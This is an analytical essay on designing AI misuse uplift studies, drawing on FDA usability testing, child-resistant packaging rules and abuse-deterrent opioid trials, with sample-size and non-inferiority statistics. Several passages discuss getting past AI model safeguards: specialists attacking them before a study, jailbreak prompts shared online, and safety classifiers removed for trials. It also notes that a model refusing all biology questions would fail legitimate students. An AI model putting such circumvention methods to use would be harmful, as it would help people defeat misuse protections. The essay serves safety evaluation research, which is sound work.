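*STREAM (ChemBio)* acknowledges that researchers can't recruit terrorists and have to make assumptions about them. Motivation is the hardest thing to imitate. Gupta and colleagues gave each participant a persona with a life history, a path to radicalisation and a motive. A persona may help participants choose plausible goals, but it can't make them care about the outcome as an attacker would.

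Researchers can use money as a substitute for real users' motivation, but a bonus for success that encourages people to try harder also gives the control arm a reason to use AI secretly. Zhang and colleagues paid $28 an hour for the written tasks and $50 an hour for coding. They argue that most of the people doing written tasks had little reason to cheat because they worked in person and earned nothing extra for good results. These participants also had little financial reason to persist, and the rules let them stop if they had made no real progress since the last half-hourly check.

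How hard participants try can raise or lower the apparent uplift. If people without AI give up sooner, the study measures the model's effect on morale as well as its help with the task. It would then overstate the uplift for a determined attacker, who might have kept going without AI. But if volunteers with AI stop after one poor answer, the study may miss help that an attacker would have obtained by asking again.

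Time is easier to measure than motivation. Zhang cites 272 American terrorism cases with usable information on planning time. About a quarter of the plots took less than 20 days, half took more than 95, and a quarter took more than 285. The trial by Hong and colleagues lasted eight weeks, longer than the shortest quarter of those plots but shorter than the median. The comparison is rough because the 272 cases come from a set of 1,360, most didn't involve the kinds of weapon that worry AI developers, and plotters don't necessarily work on their plans every day.

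Secret AI use in the control arm makes a model look safer than it is. Suppose that 10% of people succeed without AI and 40% succeed with it. If a quarter of the control arm secretly uses AI and benefits as much as everyone else, its measured success rate is:

$$0.75 \times 10\% + 0.25 \times 40\% = 17.5\%$$

The study would then find a ratio of about 2.3 when the true ratio is 4. Zhang and colleagues logged every use of the models on their own platform, but they couldn't rule out use elsewhere. Supervision is even harder in a study that lasts weeks, because participants go home. Researchers could ask participants afterwards whether they had used AI, promising that the answer won't affect their pay, and report how much the result would change if a given share had.

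### What the STREAM standard can fix

*STREAM (ChemBio)* draws on consultation with 23 experts from government, civil society, academia and AI companies. Its 28 criteria, in six categories, cover the threat, the test's construction, how testers drew out the model's abilities, the model's performance, the baseline and the interpretation. A report earns one point for meeting a criterion, half a point for partly meeting it and nothing otherwise. Under the standard, a report that does not meet all 28 is insufficient for independent scrutiny.

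The scored criteria apply to benchmarks. Uplift studies get only preliminary advice in an appendix, which recommends running pilots, consulting specialists on the design, and stating where the study differs from the threat. For example, researchers whose study lasts a few days should state that people might learn much more from a model over several months. The appendix also refers researchers to guidelines for clinical trials, including one on missing data, which would help when participants drop out.

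The standard's template for benchmarks also has fields for how testers recruited human participants, what bias this might have introduced, and the participants' qualifications, time limits, permitted tools and any performance incentives. Researchers could report the same details for both arms of an uplift study. If some details would help an attacker, *STREAM (ChemBio)* suggests showing them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publishing that body's statement.

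These are mostly remedies for poor reporting. They let readers see how far the volunteers differ from the actors of concern, but they don't make a sample of unmotivated students more representative of those actors.

### Whether a skilled volunteer gives an upper bound

Researchers might try to avoid the problem by recruiting volunteers who are better placed than any likely attacker. They could pay skilled people well, train them to use AI, remove the model's safeguards and supply a laboratory. Volunteers also don't have to hide from the police or buy materials without attracting attention. If these volunteers still failed, it would seem safe to assume that real attackers would too.

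This is a good argument when the volunteers really are better placed, but the participants so far have not been in every respect. Zhang and colleagues' novices often did worse than the model alone, so a person who simply copied its answers would have beaten them. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, 40% of participants with AI never uploaded an image for it to analyse. Those who used AI more did no better, and Hong and colleagues suggest that effective use may take more prompting skill than participants gained from their four hours of training and later practice. (People who are stuck may also ask more questions, so this result doesn't show that heavier use is useless.)

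Testing excellent volunteers gives an upper bound on success, but not on uplift. Suppose AI raises the success rate of skilled people from 60% to 75% and that of novices from 5% to 20%. It multiplies the skilled group's success rate by only 1.25, compared with 4 for novices. A study of skilled people alone would miss most of the relative change for novices, though it would still be the right study for finding out how far someone can get with the model's help.

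Results from a volunteer working alone for eight weeks also can't set an upper limit on what a team could do in a year. Researchers can defend an upper bound only for the profile they tested, such as one trained person with a supplied laboratory and a two-month deadline.

The number of people in each group matters as well. If $N$ people in a group attempt a harmful sequence, and AI raises their success rate from $p_0$ to $p_1$, the expected number of additional successes is:

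$$N(p_1 - p_0)$$

Suppose 1,000 novices and 10 trained people make an attempt. If AI raises the novices' success rate from 0.5% to 2%, 15 more novices succeed. If it raises the trained people's rate from 20% to 40%, only two more trained people succeed. With 50 novices instead of 1,000, the trained people would account for most of the increase. Nobody knows the real numbers, so researchers should report each group's success rates separately instead of averaging them.

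## How many participants: what fifteen users can and cannot show

FDA's minimum of 15 participants per user group comes from research on how quickly testers find flaws in an interface. That number works fairly well for finding flaws, but an uplift study has to measure a difference between two arms, and with 15 people in each it would miss many effects that matter.

### The chance of seeing an error at least once

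Suppose a share $p$ of users would make a particular error with a device. Each participant then has a chance of $1-p$ of avoiding it. If participants act independently, the chance that all $n$ of them avoid it is $(1-p)^n$, so the chance that the tester sees the error at least once is:

$$P(\text{seen at least once}) = 1-(1-p)^n$$

| Share of users who would make the error | 5 participants | 15 participants | 30 participants |
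|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 14% | 26% |
| 5% | 23% | 54% | 79% |
| 10% | 41% | 79% | 96% |
| 20% | 67% | 96% | Over 99% |
| 31% | 84% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

An error that one user in five would make is almost certain to appear in a test with 15 participants. An error that one user in 20 would make appears in only slightly more than half of such tests, and an error that one in 100 would make usually does not appear, even if it could be fatal.

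The usability researcher Robert Virzi applied this formula to interface tests in 1992, as did Jakob Nielsen and Thomas Landauer the following year. If every problem in an interface is equally easy to find, the formula also gives the share of problems a test should uncover. Nielsen later used an average $p$ of 31%, at which five participants find about 84% of the problems and 15 find nearly all. He recommended three tests with five people each, so that designers could fix problems between tests. Many practitioners remembered only the number five, even though Nielsen and Landauer had found that $p$ varied widely between studies.

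### Faulkner's 60 users

*Beyond the five-user assumption* (Faulkner, 2003) checked the rule against real data. Sixty people with varying computer experience used the same software, and Faulkner drew random groups from them to see how many of the known problems each group had encountered. FDA reproduces the results for 100 groups of each size.

| People in the group | Problems found by the worst group | Average |
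|---|---|---|
| 5 | 55% | 86% |
| 10 | 82% | 95% |
| 15 | 90% | 97% |
| 20 | 95% | 98% |
| 30 | 97% | 99% |

Groups of five found, on average, close to the share of problems Nielsen predicted, but a tester with only five participants depends heavily on luck. One group found 99% of the problems and another found 55%. The worst group of 15 found 90%.

Faulkner's averages are also evidence of a possible flaw in the formula. Groups of five found an average of 86% of the problems, which implies a $p$ of about 32%. If every problem had that same $p$, groups of 15 would miss only 0.3% of the problems. Faulkner's missed about 3%, probably because some problems were much harder to find than others.

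The percentages are probably also too high, because they are based only on problems that at least one of the 60 people had. If an error affects 1% of users, there is a 55% chance that none of the 60 people will make it, in which case it is left out of the total.

### FDA's reasons for choosing 15

FDA doesn't rely on the formula. It says published estimates assume that the chance of meeting a problem is fixed, known and the same for every participant, and that problems are independent of one another. FDA considers all of these assumptions unrealistic. It thinks the differences between people matter most, because the chance of an error depends on a user's abilities and experience, how often they do the task and where they do it.

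A maker can't estimate most of this before the test, so FDA thinks it would be extremely difficult to write a formula for the statistically correct sample size. It relies instead on Faulkner's results, in which 15 people found most of the problems and doubling that to 30 added less than two percentage points on average. FDA therefore calls 15 a "practical minimum" and warns that some types of device may need more. FDA seems to have kept this advice in its August 2026 revision, since Research Collective lists no change to it.

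One study of one piece of software is weak evidence for a number that so many device makers use. The case for 15 is stronger if the maker has already tested the device during development. Slides published by the US National Academies say these earlier tests typically include five to eight people per user group. A maker that runs three rounds with six people each, then a validation test with 15, has watched 33 people. If an error affects 10% of users and the maker never changes the part of the interface that causes it, the chance of seeing the error at least once rises from 79% with 15 people to 97% with 33.

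### Problems that few users meet

Schmettow, Vos and Schraagen (2013) tested a prototype infusion pump with 34 users in *With how many users should you test a medical infusion pump?* The testing uncovered problems less efficiently than much of the literature would suggest, so a small test might miss more of them than expected. The results were also volatile at small and moderate sample sizes, partly because the users differed so much from one another.

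Vandewalle, Caron and colleagues later reanalysed the data in *Estimating the number of usability problems affecting medical devices* (2020). The 34 users, all intensive care nurses or anaesthetists, had encountered 107 different problems. Methods that assume all problems are equally easy to find give an estimated total of 107, which would mean the test had found every problem. When Vandewalle and colleagues allowed detection rates to differ between problems, they estimated a total of 120, with a 95% interval from 112 to 143. Schmettow and colleagues' earlier statistical model gives a similar total of 122.

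The reanalysis estimated a median detection rate of 13.6%, with wide variation between problems. On those figures, nearly a quarter of the problems would each affect fewer than 5% of users, and the average rate would be about 21%. If every problem had a rate of 21%, 15 users would find 97% of them. With the variation that Vandewalle and colleagues estimated, 15 users would find only about 76%, missing about 29 of 120 problems instead of three or four.

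The easy problems account for the gap. They turn up early and then again and again, which raises the average detection rate without adding anything new, while the rare ones take far more participants to find. (The pump was an early prototype, and the count covers usability problems of every kind, so these figures probably overstate what a validation test of a finished pump would miss.)

An older test of office software looks even worse. Its 15 participants found 145 problems, about half of which only one person encountered. When so many problems appear only once, there are probably many more that nobody found. Vandewalle and colleagues estimate a total of 382, and the model by Schmettow and colleagues gives 449, with an interval from 256 to 1,301. Both estimates are uncertain because the detection rates lie outside the range in which Vandewalle and colleagues had tested the methods. Even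 so, the 15 participants may have found well under half of the problems.

Vandewalle and colleagues criticise FDA's minimum of 15 participants for resting on an estimate that ignores these differences, and recommend at least 20 for their own method. The criticism is only partly fair, because FDA also rejects that estimate's assumptions and took its number from Faulkner's observations. But those observations came from software whose problems seem to have been unusually easy to find.

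Both research teams would prefer to use the results to decide when to stop recruiting. After every few sessions, the manufacturer estimates how many problems remain undiscovered, and keeps recruiting until the estimate falls below a target set in advance. This "late control" strategy makes more sense than any fixed number of participants, although the estimate can't show whether the remaining problems are trivial or deadly.

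*The Optimal Sample Size for Usability Testing, From the Manufacturer's Perspective* weighs the expected loss from undetected errors against the cost of more participants. For a needle-free adrenaline injector, the results from the first 20 people implied an optimal sample of 100. This is an extreme case, since people use the injector in emergencies and an error could be fatal, but it shows that the right number can be far above 15.

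### Why FDA doesn't accept a pass rate

All of this research is about finding problems. FDA describes the validation test as primarily qualitative. Testers record use errors to find out which part of the interface caused them, not to measure how often each error occurs or show that its rate is below some limit.

The National Academies slides give an example of a target that FDA won't accept in a submission: 90% of first-time users with minimal training will program an intravenous pump in under five minutes. Some manufacturers had tried to game such targets by reporting that they beat the number and leaving the remaining failures unexplained. A 95% pass rate is not reassuring if the other 5% of users set a fatal dose.

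A sample of 15 gives a poor estimate of the error rate. If 3 of 15 participants make an error, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 4% to 48%. The device maker doesn't need a better estimate to see that something is wrong and ask the three participants what happened.

Uplift studies need to estimate how much AI access changes performance. *How To Specify the Participant Group Size for Usability Studies* warns that the literature on sample size deals almost entirely with finding problems, while many usability studies compare two interfaces, and listing problems matters little in them. An uplift study is also a comparison, so researchers can't justify 15 people per arm by citing FDA.

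### When nobody succeeds

Suppose 15 people use an AI model and none of them completes a surrogate task. Researchers can run the discovery formula backwards to see what success rates this result still allows. They look for the rate at which there would be only a 5% chance of seeing no successes:

$$(1-p)^{15}=0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/15}\approx 0.18$$

The true rate could therefore be as high as 18%, the one-sided 95% upper bound. At that rate, about 36 of 200 people attempting the task would succeed. The bound falls slowly as the sample grows.

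| People who tried, with no successes | Highest success rate still compatible with the result |
|---|---|
| 15 | 18% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

For samples of 30 or more, dividing 3 by the number of people gives nearly the same answer.

The same bound applies to a device. If 15 nurses use a pump without a dangerous error, the true error rate could still be as high as 18%. The maker has other reasons to believe the rate is much lower, including the task analysis, the record of similar pumps and earlier tests. Researchers who study a new AI model usually have less evidence of this kind, so they have to rely on a result of 0 out of 15 more than it justifies.

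### Two arms of 15

With a control arm, researchers can ask whether chance alone would explain the difference. Fisher's exact test takes the total number of successes as given and calculates how often random assignment would divide them at least as unevenly between the arms. Suppose nobody succeeds in a control arm of 15 and five people succeed in an AI arm of 15. The two-sided P value is:

$$P = 2\times\frac{\binom{15}{5}}{\binom{30}{5}} = 2\times\frac{3003}{142506}\approx 0.042$$

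At least five people must succeed for the P value to fall below the usual threshold of 0.05. With four successes, it is 0.10. If researchers had decided in advance to look only for an increase, they could use a one-sided test, and four successes would be just enough. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a stricter threshold of 0.005 for new claims, which would require eight successes, more than half the arm.

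Suppose that nobody can do the task unaided and the AI model raises the success rate to 20%. For a serious harmful task, that would be a frightening result. But a study with 15 people in the AI arm would need at least five successes to report a significant difference, and it would have only a 16% chance of getting them. Even if the model raised the success rate to a third, the study would miss the effect about 40% of the time.

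Researchers shouldn't treat a non-significant result as reassuring. If 4 of 15 people succeed with the model and none without it, the best estimate is a rise of 27 percentage points in the success rate, whether or not the difference is statistically significant. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sensibly emphasises estimates with confidence intervals over labelling results significant or not significant, since a wide interval would show how uncertain the estimate is.

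Fifteen participants can still be useful, as they are to a device maker. If a tenth of users would find a particular way past an obstacle with the model's help, researchers watching 15 people have a 79% chance of seeing it at least once. A single observation may be enough to suggest a safeguard or to show what the main study should measure.

### Detecting a rise from 5% to 10%

Smaller effects need far more people. Let $p_0$ be the success rate without the AI model, $p_1$ the rate with it and $\bar p$ the average of the two. The standard formula for the number of people needed in each arm is:

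$$n = \frac{\left(z_{\alpha/2}\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + z_\beta\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)+p_1(1-p_1)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_0)^2}$$

The first $z$ value depends on how much risk of a false alarm the researchers accept, and is 1.96 for a two-sided threshold of 0.05. The second depends on statistical power, the chance of detecting a real effect, and is 0.84 for a power of 80%.

For a rise from 5% to 10%, the formula gives 435 people per arm, or 870 in total. Fisher's exact test, which is more cautious, requires about 474 per arm. For comparison, the trial by Hong and colleagues had 76 people in one arm and 77 in the other. The next table applies the same formula to other effects and adds the 95% power that Vaccaro and colleagues recommend for misuse studies.

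| Success rate without and with AI | People per arm, 80% power | People per arm, 95% power |
|---|---|---|
| 5% and 25% | 49 | 80 |
| 5% and 15% | 141 | 231 |
| 5% and 10% | 435 | 719 |
| 50% and 55% | 1,565 | 2,590 |

A study with 50 people in each arm is reasonable for detecting a rise in the success rate from 5% to 25%, but it has little chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 10%. A five-point rise is even harder to detect near 50%, where success rates vary most from sample to sample. This is another reason to study limiting steps, where few people succeed unaided and a given rise in percentage points is easier to detect.

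### A device study that does compare

One type of study in the FDA tradition has a comparison group. A pharmacist may give a patient a generic injector in place of the brand the patient has used for years. If the two work differently, the patient's habits could cause an error, such as removing the wrong cap. Makers of generic products that combine a drug with a device therefore sometimes run a comparative use human factors study, which compares the errors people make with the generic and with the original.

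According to Witzmann (2025), in slides for a conference on generic drugs, a generic needn't be identical to the original product, but doctors and patients must be able to expect the same clinical effect and safety profile when they follow the label. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reports that FDA considers it critical that patients can switch to the generic without retraining or more help from a physician before they use it.

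FDA gives its advice on these studies in *Comparative Analyses and Related Comparative Use Human Factors Studies*, a draft issued in January 2017. It still seems to be a draft, since FDA's training slides call it one and no final version appears to have replaced it. The maker first compares the two products' labels, tasks and physical designs, and needs a study with users only if differences remain that could matter.

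Unlike in an ordinary validation test, the maker measures error rates and calculates the sample size from the difference it needs to rule out. It has to show that the generic's error rate isn't higher than the original's by more than a set amount, called the non-inferiority margin. It doesn't have to show that the generic is better, or that the two rates are exactly equal, which no finite study could do.

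If $e_G$ and $e_O$ are the error rates for the generic and the original, and $\delta$ is the margin, the maker begins by assuming that the generic is unacceptable:

$$H_0: e_G-e_O \geq \delta$$

To reject that assumption, the upper end of the confidence interval for the difference must lie below the margin, $\delta$. If the margin is 10 percentage points, the generic passes when the interval runs from −4 to 7 points. The generic fails if a smaller study gives an interval from −12 to 15 points, even though the difference is not statistically significant.

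Suppose that 10% of users make a critical error with either product, the margin is 10 percentage points, and the maker accepts a 5% risk of wrongly passing a bad generic. The maker then needs about 112 people using each product for an 80% chance of passing. Halving the margin roughly quadruples that number, to 446. The maker can recruit fewer people by having each person use both products in random order, since each then serves as their own comparison.

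### Testing for "no meaningful uplift"

This design suits AI developers who want to claim that a model gives no meaningful uplift. In both cases, someone wants to show that a new product doesn't cause many more bad events than the existing alternative. Researchers only have to replace the patient's error with the participant's success, and the original injector with ordinary internet access:

$$H_0: p_1-p_0 \geq \delta$$

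In an ordinary comparison, researchers assume no uplift until the data show otherwise, so a study that is too small leaves that reassuring assumition in place. In a non-inferiority study, they start by assuming that uplift is at least as large as the margin. A small study will then usually fail to show that the model is safe, which gives the developer a reason to recruit more people.

The number of participants needed depends on the margin. The next table is for the case where the true success rate is 5% in both arms, so the model gives no uplift. As before, the risk of false reassurance is 5% and the chance of passing is 80%.

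| Margin | People per arm |
|---|---|
| 10 percentage points | 59 |
| 5 percentage points | 235 |
| 2 percentage points | 1,469 |

These figures come from a standard approximation, which is rough when few people succeed. They are also optimistic. If the model actually raises success from 5% to 7%, a developer with a margin of five points needs about 774 people per arm, because the real effect is closer to the margin.

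Choosing the margin is harder for AI than for a generic injector. The original injector is already on sale, so regulators have accepted its error rate and can ask how much worse is tolerable. Nobody has accepted a rate at which people succeed at building weapons with a search engine. Researchers would have to derive the margin from the threat by deciding how many extra successes would be too many, and fix it before the study, as with the outcome measure.

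A margin in percentage points, like the ten-point rule that Gupta and colleagues used, can hide a large relative increase. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, the data roughly rule out a rise of much more than five points but are compatible with a doubling. For serious misuse, it would be safer to require a model to stay below both a percentage-point limit and a ratio limit.

In a non-inferiority study, an impossible task or secret AI use in the control arm makes the two arms look alike, so with a large enough sample the study can pass easily, whatever its margin. Researchers could partly guard against this well-known weakness by adding a third arm given help that should work, such as a skilled tutor. If the tutor doesn't raise the success rate either, the study couldn't have detected uplift from a model.

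Testing a complete harmful sequence can require an impractically large number of participants. If one person in 1,000 can finish unaided, a developer that wants to rule out a doubling of that rate needs more than 12,000 people per arm. The design is much more practical for single limiting steps, where success rates are higher. But gains at several steps multiply, so the margin for each step has to be small enough to keep the whole sequence within its limit.

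## Deliberate misuse and tests in which the user is meant to fail

Device makers plan a validation test around people who are trying to use the device properly, whereas uplift studies are about people who want to do harm. FDA's device guidance contains little about such people. Two other American product tests study people who are meant to fail. In one, small children try to open medicine packaging, and in the other, recreational drug users rate opioids designed to be harder to abuse. The rules for these tests contain nothing about AI, so any lesson for uplift studies is an inference.

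### Where device testing stops

In its 2016 guidance, FDA defines abnormal use as an intentional act or omission that reflects "violative or reckless use or sabotage" and that the maker can't reasonably control through interface design. It adds that human factors methods generally can't control such use. According to Research Collective's paraphrase of the August 2026 revision, use is abnormal only if the user deliberately departs from normal use and the maker can't control the risk through the interface by "any further reasonable means".

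Both versions require that the user act on purpose and that the maker have no reasonable way left to control the risk through the interface. If the paraphrase is close to FDA's wording, "any further" makes the second requirement a little stricter, because a maker can't call behaviour abnormal until it has taken the reasonable precautions.

FDA wants makers to evaluate foreseeable misuse "to the extent possible", including use by people the device isn't meant for but who will predictably get hold of it. The label should warn about such use and its possible consequences. FDA also lists inappropriate habits that the maker anticipated and could have addressed but didn't as a source of use-related hazards, so a maker may still need to address deliberate acts.

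The cases below are illustrative, and FDA might classify some of them differently.

| Case | On purpose? | Could the interface reasonably reduce the risk? | Likely category |
|---|---|---|---|
| A patient misreads a glucose meter | No | Yes, with larger digits | Use error |
| A nurse habitually silences an alarm that sounds too often | Yes | Yes, with fewer false alarms | Foreseeable misuse |
| A child finds a parent's injector and presses the button | Partly | Yes, with a lock | Foreseeable misuse by an unintended user |
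| A patient reuses a single-use lancet to save money | Yes | Yes, with a needle that locks after use | Foreseeable misuse |
| A technician removes a well-protected safety interlock to save time | Yes | Hardly any further | Abnormal use |
| A carer uses a pump to poison a patient | Yes | Hardly, since the carer needs the same controls as an honest one | Abnormal use |

A person who asks an AI model for help with an attack acts on purpose, but the second condition for abnormal use is harder to meet. A developer can train a model to recognise and refuse many harmful requests, whereas a pump has no way to distinguish a poisoner from a nurse. FDA's definition of the interface includes the device's logic of operation, which would cover refusals. Under FDA's wording, much deliberate misuse of AI would therefore count as foreseeable misuse, which the maker should evaluate. Only misuse that reasonable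 safeguards can't prevent would be abnormal use, and a developer can't know how much of it there is until it has tested the safeguards.

### Children who try to open the package

American law requires special packaging for many medicines and household chemicals. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Poison Prevention Packaging* (1973), the packaging must be significantly difficult for children under five to open, or to get a harmful amount out of, within a reasonable time, but not difficult for normal adults to use. The regulation explicitly doesn't require the packaging to stop every child.

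Testers recruit children in panels of 50, of whom 30% are 42 to 44 months old, 40% are 45 to 48 months and 30% are 49 to 51 months. The rule protects children under five, so these children are fairly old for it. That makes sense because they are more likely to succeed than toddlers, but a child who is nearly five may still be stronger and cleverer than anyone on the panel.

The children work in pairs in a familiar place, such as their nursery school. The tester hands each child an identical package and asks them to try to open it. They have five minutes and may bang the package, pry at it, talk to each other and watch each other's attempts. The tester encourages any child who gives up, but doesn't offer a reward or call it a game.

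If either child hasn't opened their package after five minutes, the tester opens another one in front of them, at normal speed and without explanation. If they haven't both tried using their teeth, the tester tells them they may. The children then get another five minutes. Afterwards, the tester warns them never to open such packages when they are alone.

To pass, a package must keep out at least 85% of the children in the first five minutes and at least 80% over the full ten. Testers don't always need 200 children to find out, because the Code of Federal Regulations sets limits at which they can stop early:

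| Children tested so far | Openings in first 5 minutes: pass | Openings in first 5 minutes: fail | Openings in 10 minutes: pass | Openings in 10 minutes: fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3 or fewer | 11 or more | 5 or fewer | 15 or more |
| 100 | 10 or fewer | 19 or more | 15 or fewer | 25 or more |
| 150 | 18 or fewer | 26 or more | 25 or fewer | 35 or more |
| 200 | 30 or fewer | 31 or more | 40 or fewer | 41 or more |

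If a result falls between the limits, the testers add another 50 children. A package that 10% of children can open within ten minutes has about a 62% chance of meeting the ten-minute limit with the first panel. If 20% can open it, exactly the limit, it has about a 5% chance of passing with the first panel and a 6% chance of failing, so the test usually continues. The test therefore tends to use more children when a package is close to the limit.

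Researchers could use the same approach for short tests of AI safeguards, provided they set the stopping rules in advance. It would save less in an eight-week laboratory trial, because most participants would start before anyone finished. A package passes even if 40 of 200 children open it, although the true rate could be about 25%. For serious misuse, the criterion should be stricter, with the upper end of the confidence interval below the limit, as in a non-inferiority study.

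### Adults who must still get in

A bottle that nobody could open would pass the children's test, so a second test uses 100 adults aged 50 to 70. Half are at least 60, and 70% are women. Each works alone, with only the instructions that come with the package, and has five minutes to open and close it, then one minute to do the same with an identical package. At least 90% must open the first package and then open and properly close the second.

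Testers give two ordinary containers to anyone who can't open the first package. They replace people who can't open and close those, and don't count them towards the 100. This isolates the difficulty that the safeguard adds, but it also removes some of the people who would struggle most. The regulation makes some allowance for them by letting a manufacturer sell one size in ordinary packaging, if it also supplies the child-resistant kind and labels the ordinary one as meant for households without young children.

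Before 1995, the adults in the test were aged 18 to 45. The age range changed because more adults will use child-resistant packages if they find them easier to handle (Federal Register, 1995). A cap doesn't protect children if an older adult finds it too difficult and leaves it off the bottle.

When testers can't see or measure whether an adult has closed a package properly, the regulator gives the package to children. If the children open more than 20% of the packages that adults seem to have closed, each opening above that 20% counts as an adult failure. For example, if five of 100 adults fail outright and children open 23 of the other 95 packages, four openings are above the 20% allowance of 19. That makes nine failures, so the package passes with 91%. If the children had opened 26, there would have been 12 failures and the package would have failed.

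An uplift study on its own is like the children's test without the adults' test. A model that refuses every question about biology would probably show very little uplift but be useless to biology students. Developers could therefore set both a maximum uplift on the surrogate task and a minimum success rate on legitimate work, such as 90% of students completing an ordinary laboratory exercise with the model's help. The legitimate users should include those the safeguards are most likely to block, such as vaccine researchers, whose questions may closely resemble an attacker's. If the safeguards can't accommodate them, the developer could offer vetted users a less restricted model, much like the ordinary package for households without children.

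Retesting the packages that adults have closed is also worth copying. A company that builds a product on an AI model may loosen a filter that annoys its customers, or never switch it on. A developer that tests only its own default settings would miss this, so some tests should use the settings that these companies choose.

### How much counts as getting in

For blister packs and other packaging that holds single doses, opening one dose isn't necessarily a failure of the package. Testers count a failure when a child gets into the number of doses that could seriously injure a 25-pound child, or into more than eight, whichever number is lower. If three tablets would be dangerous, the third opening is a failure. If it would take 20, the ninth opening is. (These packs only have to meet the 80% mark.)

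Researchers could define success in a misuse study in a similar way, by deciding in advance how much help would get someone past a limiting step. They would then avoid treating every piece of background information as a safeguard failure. But doses add up more predictably than facts do. One sentence that corrects a mistake could be enough to get someone past the step, while eight harmless paragraphs may be no use to anyone, so specialists would have to judge the content of what participants obtained as well as the amount.

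### A demonstration as leaked know-how

The tester shows the children how to open the package to find out how well it keeps them out once they have seen it done. AI safeguards need a similar test because people share prompts that get past them. Researchers could let participants try on their own first, then show them a working method on a harmless task and let them try again.

Researchers would need to fix one flaw in the packaging test's design. In the second five minutes, children have seen the demonstration, had more time and been told they can use their teeth, so nobody can tell which of these helped. They could randomly choose half the participants to see the demonstration and give the other half only the extra time. If 30% of the first group and 15% of the second eventually succeed, seeing the demonstration adds about 15 percentage points to the success rate.

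An AI misuse test should allow a much smaller share of participants to succeed than the packaging test does. A package that one child in five can open can still protect most children, because each child has to open it for themselves. But if one person in five finds a way past an AI model's safeguards, they can post it online for the other four to copy. A misuse test also needs participants who plan, which the children don't do. They have ten minutes, no tools and no particular reason to want what is inside, and they don't come back the next day with a better idea.

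### Opioids that resist abuse

Opioid makers face people who plan, spend money and learn from one another. FDA's *Abuse-Deterrent Opioids* (2015) explains how makers should test whether a product deters them. It defines abuse as intentional, non-therapeutic use of a drug, even once, for a desirable psychological or physiological effect. It defines misuse as taking a drug for treatment but in an inappropriate way, so what AI researchers call misuse is closer to what FDA calls abuse.

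An abuse-deterrent product only has to deter abuse meaningfully. FDA notes that an opioid must still deliver the drug to the patient, so some abuse may always remain. FDA also says that makers can generally establish deterrence only by comparing the product with another one. The opioid studies therefore resemble an uplift study more closely than device validation or the children's test does, since neither of those needs a control arm.

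FDA divides the evidence into four categories, the first three of which come before the product goes on sale:

1. In laboratory manipulation studies, technicians try to defeat the product's protections, using both simple and sophisticated methods, and record how much effort it takes.
2. In pharmacokinetic studies, researchers measure how much of the drug enters the blood and how fast, with the product intact and after manipulation.
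3. In clinical abuse-potential studies, people who use opioids recreationally try the product and rate how much they like its effects.
4. In studies after the product goes on sale, researchers look for changes in abuse, addiction, overdose and death.

Healthy volunteers can take part in the second category if they also take a medicine that blocks the opioid's effects. Researchers can then measure whether the opioid is absorbed without anyone feeling the effects that make it attractive. A surrogate task serves roughly the same purpose for a harmful sequence.

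The third category has the most careful design. Each participant normally tries the new product, a conventional opioid and a placebo in random order, without knowing which is which. Beforehand, researchers check that participants can tell the conventional opioid from the placebo. They generally exclude people who are physically dependent or in treatment, because the study could cause a relapse. The main measure is each person's highest rating on a scale from 0 to 100, where 50 is neutral.

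Let $\mu_C$ be the average peak rating for the conventional opioid and $\mu_T$ the average for the new product after manipulation. The maker has to show that:

$$\mu_C-\mu_T > \delta^*(\mu_C-50)$$

The maker chooses $\delta^*$, a fraction between 0 and 1, before the study. If people rate the conventional opioid 85 on average and $\delta^*$ is 0.3, the study must show with statistical confidence that the new product's average is more than $0.3 \times 35 = 10.5$ points lower.

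The study also has to show that participants rate the conventional opioid at least 15 points higher than the placebo. Without that check, a low rating for the new product might only mean that the participants couldn't feel the drug or didn't understand the scale. An arm with a skilled tutor would provide the same check in an uplift study.

An average can hide people whom the product doesn't deter at all. FDA therefore also recommends an analysis of each participant's reduction, either by its median or by the share of people who reach a set target. For ratings above neutral, the reduction is:

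$$\text{reduction} = \frac{c-t}{c-50}$$

Here $c$ is the person's rating of the conventional opioid and $t$ is their rating of the new one. Someone who rates them 90 and 70 has a reduction of 50%. If the maker counts the people who reach the target, it has to show that more than half of all participants did. That standard may be reasonable for a medicine, but a safeguard could meet it and still fail to stop 45% of would-be attackers.

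### Skilled attempts first

The order of these studies matters because the later ones depend on the laboratory results. The laboratory team finds the manipulation that releases the most drug, and researchers use that method in the later studies with people. Participants therefore receive a product that has been competently manipulated, rather than one altered by a method they improvised themselves. FDA suggests that makers may also want to ask people who abuse prescription opioids how they would manipulate the product.

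A study of AI misuse could begin the same way. Specialists would spend a fixed period trying to get past the model's safeguards and record how long each success took. If they found an easy method, researchers would give it to everyone in the AI arm or remove the safeguard for the study. Otherwise, an untrained volunteer's failure to get past the safeguard would only show that they hadn't yet heard of the method. The trial by Hong and colleagues did something similar to removing the safeguard by using models without their safety classifiers.

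Early results can also make later studies unnecessary. FDA's example is an extended-release product that still releases the drug slowly after manipulation, with no change in how the drug enters the blood by mouth or nose. Its maker may not need abuse-potential studies for those routes. The AI equivalent would be a smaller participant study, or none, when specialists have obtained nothing useful from the model. Cutting the study is riskier for AI than for a tablet, whose chemistry stays the same, because people keep inventing new prompts.

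### What happened to OxyContin

The painkiller OxyContin is the best-known test of whether laboratory deterrence holds up outside the laboratory. FDA approved a version that was harder to crush in April 2010, and Purdue Pharma began selling it that August. According to *Protocol*, a published plan for a study of overdoses, FDA approved label claims in April 2013 that it expected the product to reduce abuse by snorting and injection. FDA also required four studies of what happened after the change, and MDedge, a medical news site, reports their results:

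| Data | Result |
|---|---|
| 66,897 assessments of people under evaluation for substance use or entering addiction treatment | Injecting and snorting of OxyContin fell by up to 52% relative to other opioids |
| 308,465 calls to poison centres | Calls about intentional exposure fell by up to 28% |
| 63,528 people entering methadone clinics or other treatment | Abuse of OxyContin fell by up to 27% relative to other opioids, with no information on the route |
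| Insurance claims for 297,836 OxyContin patients and 659,673 patients on comparison drugs | No evidence of an effect on overdoses |

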